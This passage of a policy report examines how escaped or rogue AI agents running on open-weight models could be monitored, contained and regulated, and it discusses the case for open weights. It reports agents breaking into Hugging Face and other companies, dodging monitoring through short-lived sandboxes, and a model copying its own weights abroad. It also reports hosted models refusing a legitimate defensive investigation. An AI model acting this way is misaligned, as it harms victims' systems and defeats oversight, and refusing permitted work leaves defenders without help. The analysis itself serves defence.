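Deployers can avoid cloud companies altogether. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe notes that an attacker can run the model on eight H200 chips "in a warehouse somewhere". Before GLM-5.2, he argues, attackers who wanted a capable agent had to use a hosted model whose provider logged their methods and targets. He expects criminals to start selling one another access to open-weight models, much as they already sell stolen passwords. Buyers could then use these models without running their own hardware or opening an account with a legitimate company.

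Private hardware matters more for deliberate release than for accidental escape. An agent on a hobbyist's own computer can escape only by getting onto someone else's machine. A cloud company's customer checks apply if the agent tries to rent a machine, but not if it breaks into one rented by a customer who has already passed them. The company may still notice that a long-standing customer's machine has started behaving oddly, but nobody monitors a television box in this way.

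Short-lived machines are also hard to monitor. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they worked through many temporary sandboxes and kept moving the system that directed them from one public service to another, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Such a machine may no longer exist by the time a company investigates a complaint about it.

Stricter checks would take some privacy and time from legitimate users and exclude people without the right documents. Companies with confidential data would object if monitoring covered their models' activity as well as network traffic. These drawbacks are a reason to check only customers who rent servers able to run the largest models, but people could then run small models without being checked.

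### At the target

An agent that spreads by breaking into other machines depends on their owners leaving them open to attack. Owners can patch known flaws, close internet-facing control panels and debugging connections, and remove login keys from machines that don't need them. These measures work the same way no matter who launched the agent, and they don't restrict people who use open-weight models for legitimate work.

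These controls also reinforce one another. The rough estimate for an agent spreading over GPU servers put R, the average number of working copies that each copy makes, between 0.8 and 1.6. If owners secured half of the suitable machines, R would fall to 0.4–0.8. If they also found and removed each copy in half the time, it would fall to 0.2–0.4. At 0.4, one released agent leads on average to fewer than two in total, counting itself. Defenders can therefore prevent an epidemic without stopping every break-in, although this doesn't help the first victims.

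Hugging Face's experience suggests that quick detection requires both good monitoring and alerts that reach staff promptly. Its monitoring software detected the break-in by using language models to sort alarming signals from everyday noise, but the attackers still moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response. It also closed the flaws that let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen keys.

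Few owners can do all this. A company with a security team can, but the people whose television boxes joined the Kimwolf botnet probably never knew they had anything to patch. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter asking for a worldwide effort on cyber defence. Several of these companies sell the AI that they think defenders should buy. Crellin (2026) reports in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* that the letter warned of "a limited window" in which to strengthen defences.

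#### Shared incident reports

Defenders could also learn from each other's incidents. On 4 August 2026, the Linux Foundation published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. News reports describe it as a proposal by more than 120 organisations, which is the size of the Open Secure AI Alliance, the group behind the plan. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft, and the foundation invited public comment.

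The model is NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, in which pilots and others report mistakes so that everyone can learn from them. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out what members would agree to report:

- an AI system getting into someone else's system without permission
- a leak of confidential information
- an agent that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission
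- some near misses

A member would warn the affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days. A public account would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days. The duty would apply even if the operator had believed the activity was a simulation, as Anthropic's models had been told before they broke into real companies.

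Joining SAFE is voluntary, so it would not bind an unwilling deployer. Even willing companies might hesitate, since the draft gives members no legal protection for what they disclose. An Nvidia executive compared the scaffold to an aircraft's flight recorder, because it holds a record of everything the agent did. If the agent is self-hosted, the deployer owns that record and can delete it.

But victims can report even if the deployer doesn't. The Linux Foundation says SAFE might publish detection rules, tests and recommended settings based on what members learn. A company that has never heard of the deployer could use a rule written after the agent's first break-in to stop the second. This is the part of the plan most likely to help against unsupervised agents.

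### In law

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the company that releases them. It exempts developers who publish weights under a free licence from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of those models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add models below that figure.

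A capable open-weight model could stay under the threshold of 10²⁵ training calculations. Training takes roughly six calculations for each active parameter and each token of text. GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion parameters at a time, so a similar model would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the threshold (10²⁵ / (6 × 40 billion)).

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the Act. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, notes that the code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor an open-weight model after release. The code therefore encourages developers to put safeguards in place before release, document their models well and warn users.

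The Act imposes much less on people who run agents without sandboxes. Its definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a hobbyist running an agent is not a deployer. For professional deployers, its main duties, such as human oversight, apply only to high-risk uses like hiring and credit scoring. Someone who retrains a model can take on a developer's duties, but the Commission's guidance sets the threshold at about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Anthropic removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals with about $4,400 of computing, far below that threshold.

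In the United States, President Trump withdrew his predecessor's order on AI safety in January 2025. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that no enforceable federal rules dealt specifically with open-weight models. States have since added some duties for developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the makers of the largest models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It too applies to the developer, not to whoever runs the model.

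A person who runs an agent mostly faces the same laws as everyone else. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into computers intentionally or to spread a program that damages them, so it covers someone who releases a worm on purpose. A careless deployer whose agent breaks into a hospital's computers may not have had the intent the statute requires, but the hospital could still sue for negligence.

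Developers sometimes set their own rules for a model's use in its licence. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its Llama models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

Governments can act much faster against a hosted model than against an open-weight one. AI Central reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, and lifted the order 18 days later. Anthropic could comply because the models ran on its servers. A similar order to Z.ai about GLM-5.2 would leave every downloaded copy working.

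All of these laws can be enforced only against a known person or company. When Hugging Face published its first account of the break-in, on 16 July, it didn't know which model had attacked it. OpenAI says its own security team also noticed the agents' unusual activity, and the company came forward. A self-hosted agent has no provider to do that. The attack on Taiwan and the campaign by the hacker known as knaithe came to light only because the attackers left their files exposed, and nobody has confirmed who carried out the attack on Taiwan.

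Punishment can also come too late to prevent harm. A court convicted Robert Morris for releasing a worm in 1988, but only after it had spread through the early internet. The threat of prosecution probably makes hobbyists and companies more careful, but it has no effect on what an agent does while its owner is asleep.

### The case for open weights

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, would put less weight on restricting models. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a July 2026 letter to his readers, he accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts, but thinks it matters more that people use AI responsibly. He writes that a hammer can be made only so safe, and that whether it helps or harms depends mostly on who is holding it. He also accuses some companies of stoking fear of open models to hamper their competitors.

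His main example is the break-in at Hugging Face. A hosted model carried out the attack, other hosted models refused to help with the defence, and an open-weight model did the defensive work instead.

Hugging Face's account supports most of this. To reconstruct what the agents had done, it analysed a log of more than 17,000 events, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. It first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. None of the stolen passwords in the log left the company during the analysis. Fortune (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 also detected the attack, but Hugging Face credits it only with the analysis and doesn't name the model that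 raised the alarms.

Hugging Face drew a narrower conclusion than Ng. It advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own hardware before an incident, and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The security company Forescout argues that providers of hosted models should verify defenders in advance and give them time-limited, fully logged emergency access. That would have solved the refusals if approval came before the attack ended, but Forescout complains that vetting can take months. Even with approval, Hugging Face would still have had to send its passwords to an outside company during a break-in.

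The hammer comparison fails for malicious deployers, who matter most here. A hammer stops when its owner puts it down, while an agent can keep running. Ng's emphasis on responsible use is good advice for careless and hurried deployers, but it depends on cooperation that malicious deployers won't give. The fact that the attack came from a hosted model doesn't support the comparison either, because OpenAI could stop those agents once it knew about them.

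Openness also lets outsiders check a developer's claims. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* attributes open-source software's success to letting everyone "see, improve, and secure" it. The parallel is imperfect, because nobody can read billions of weights like program code, and a fix reaches only the users who choose to install it. But much of what is known about the danger comes from open weights. If developers had kept all weights private, Hossain and colleagues could not have tampered with 21 models, and Palisade could not have watched a model copy its own weights across four countries.

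Saxe is more worried about GLM-5.2 than Ng is but reaches a similar conclusion. Because attackers already have the model, he would rather get the best AI to as many defenders as possible, even if some attackers get it too. For weights that are already public, it is hard to see an alternative. But the fact that attackers already have this model doesn't settle whether to publish the weights of the next, more capable one.

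Tse and colleagues challenge the concern about escape more directly. Their framework leaves out loss of control because they see "no substantial evidence" that publishing weights makes it worse, though they promise to add it if such evidence appears. Z.ai has an obvious interest in this judgement, but no open-weight agent is known to have escaped so far, which is consistent with it.

This fits less well with the rest of the document, which describes in detail how a developer who publishes a model's weights loses the power to monitor the model, restrict its users or withdraw it. A provider would use those powers to end an escape that the deployer couldn't stop.
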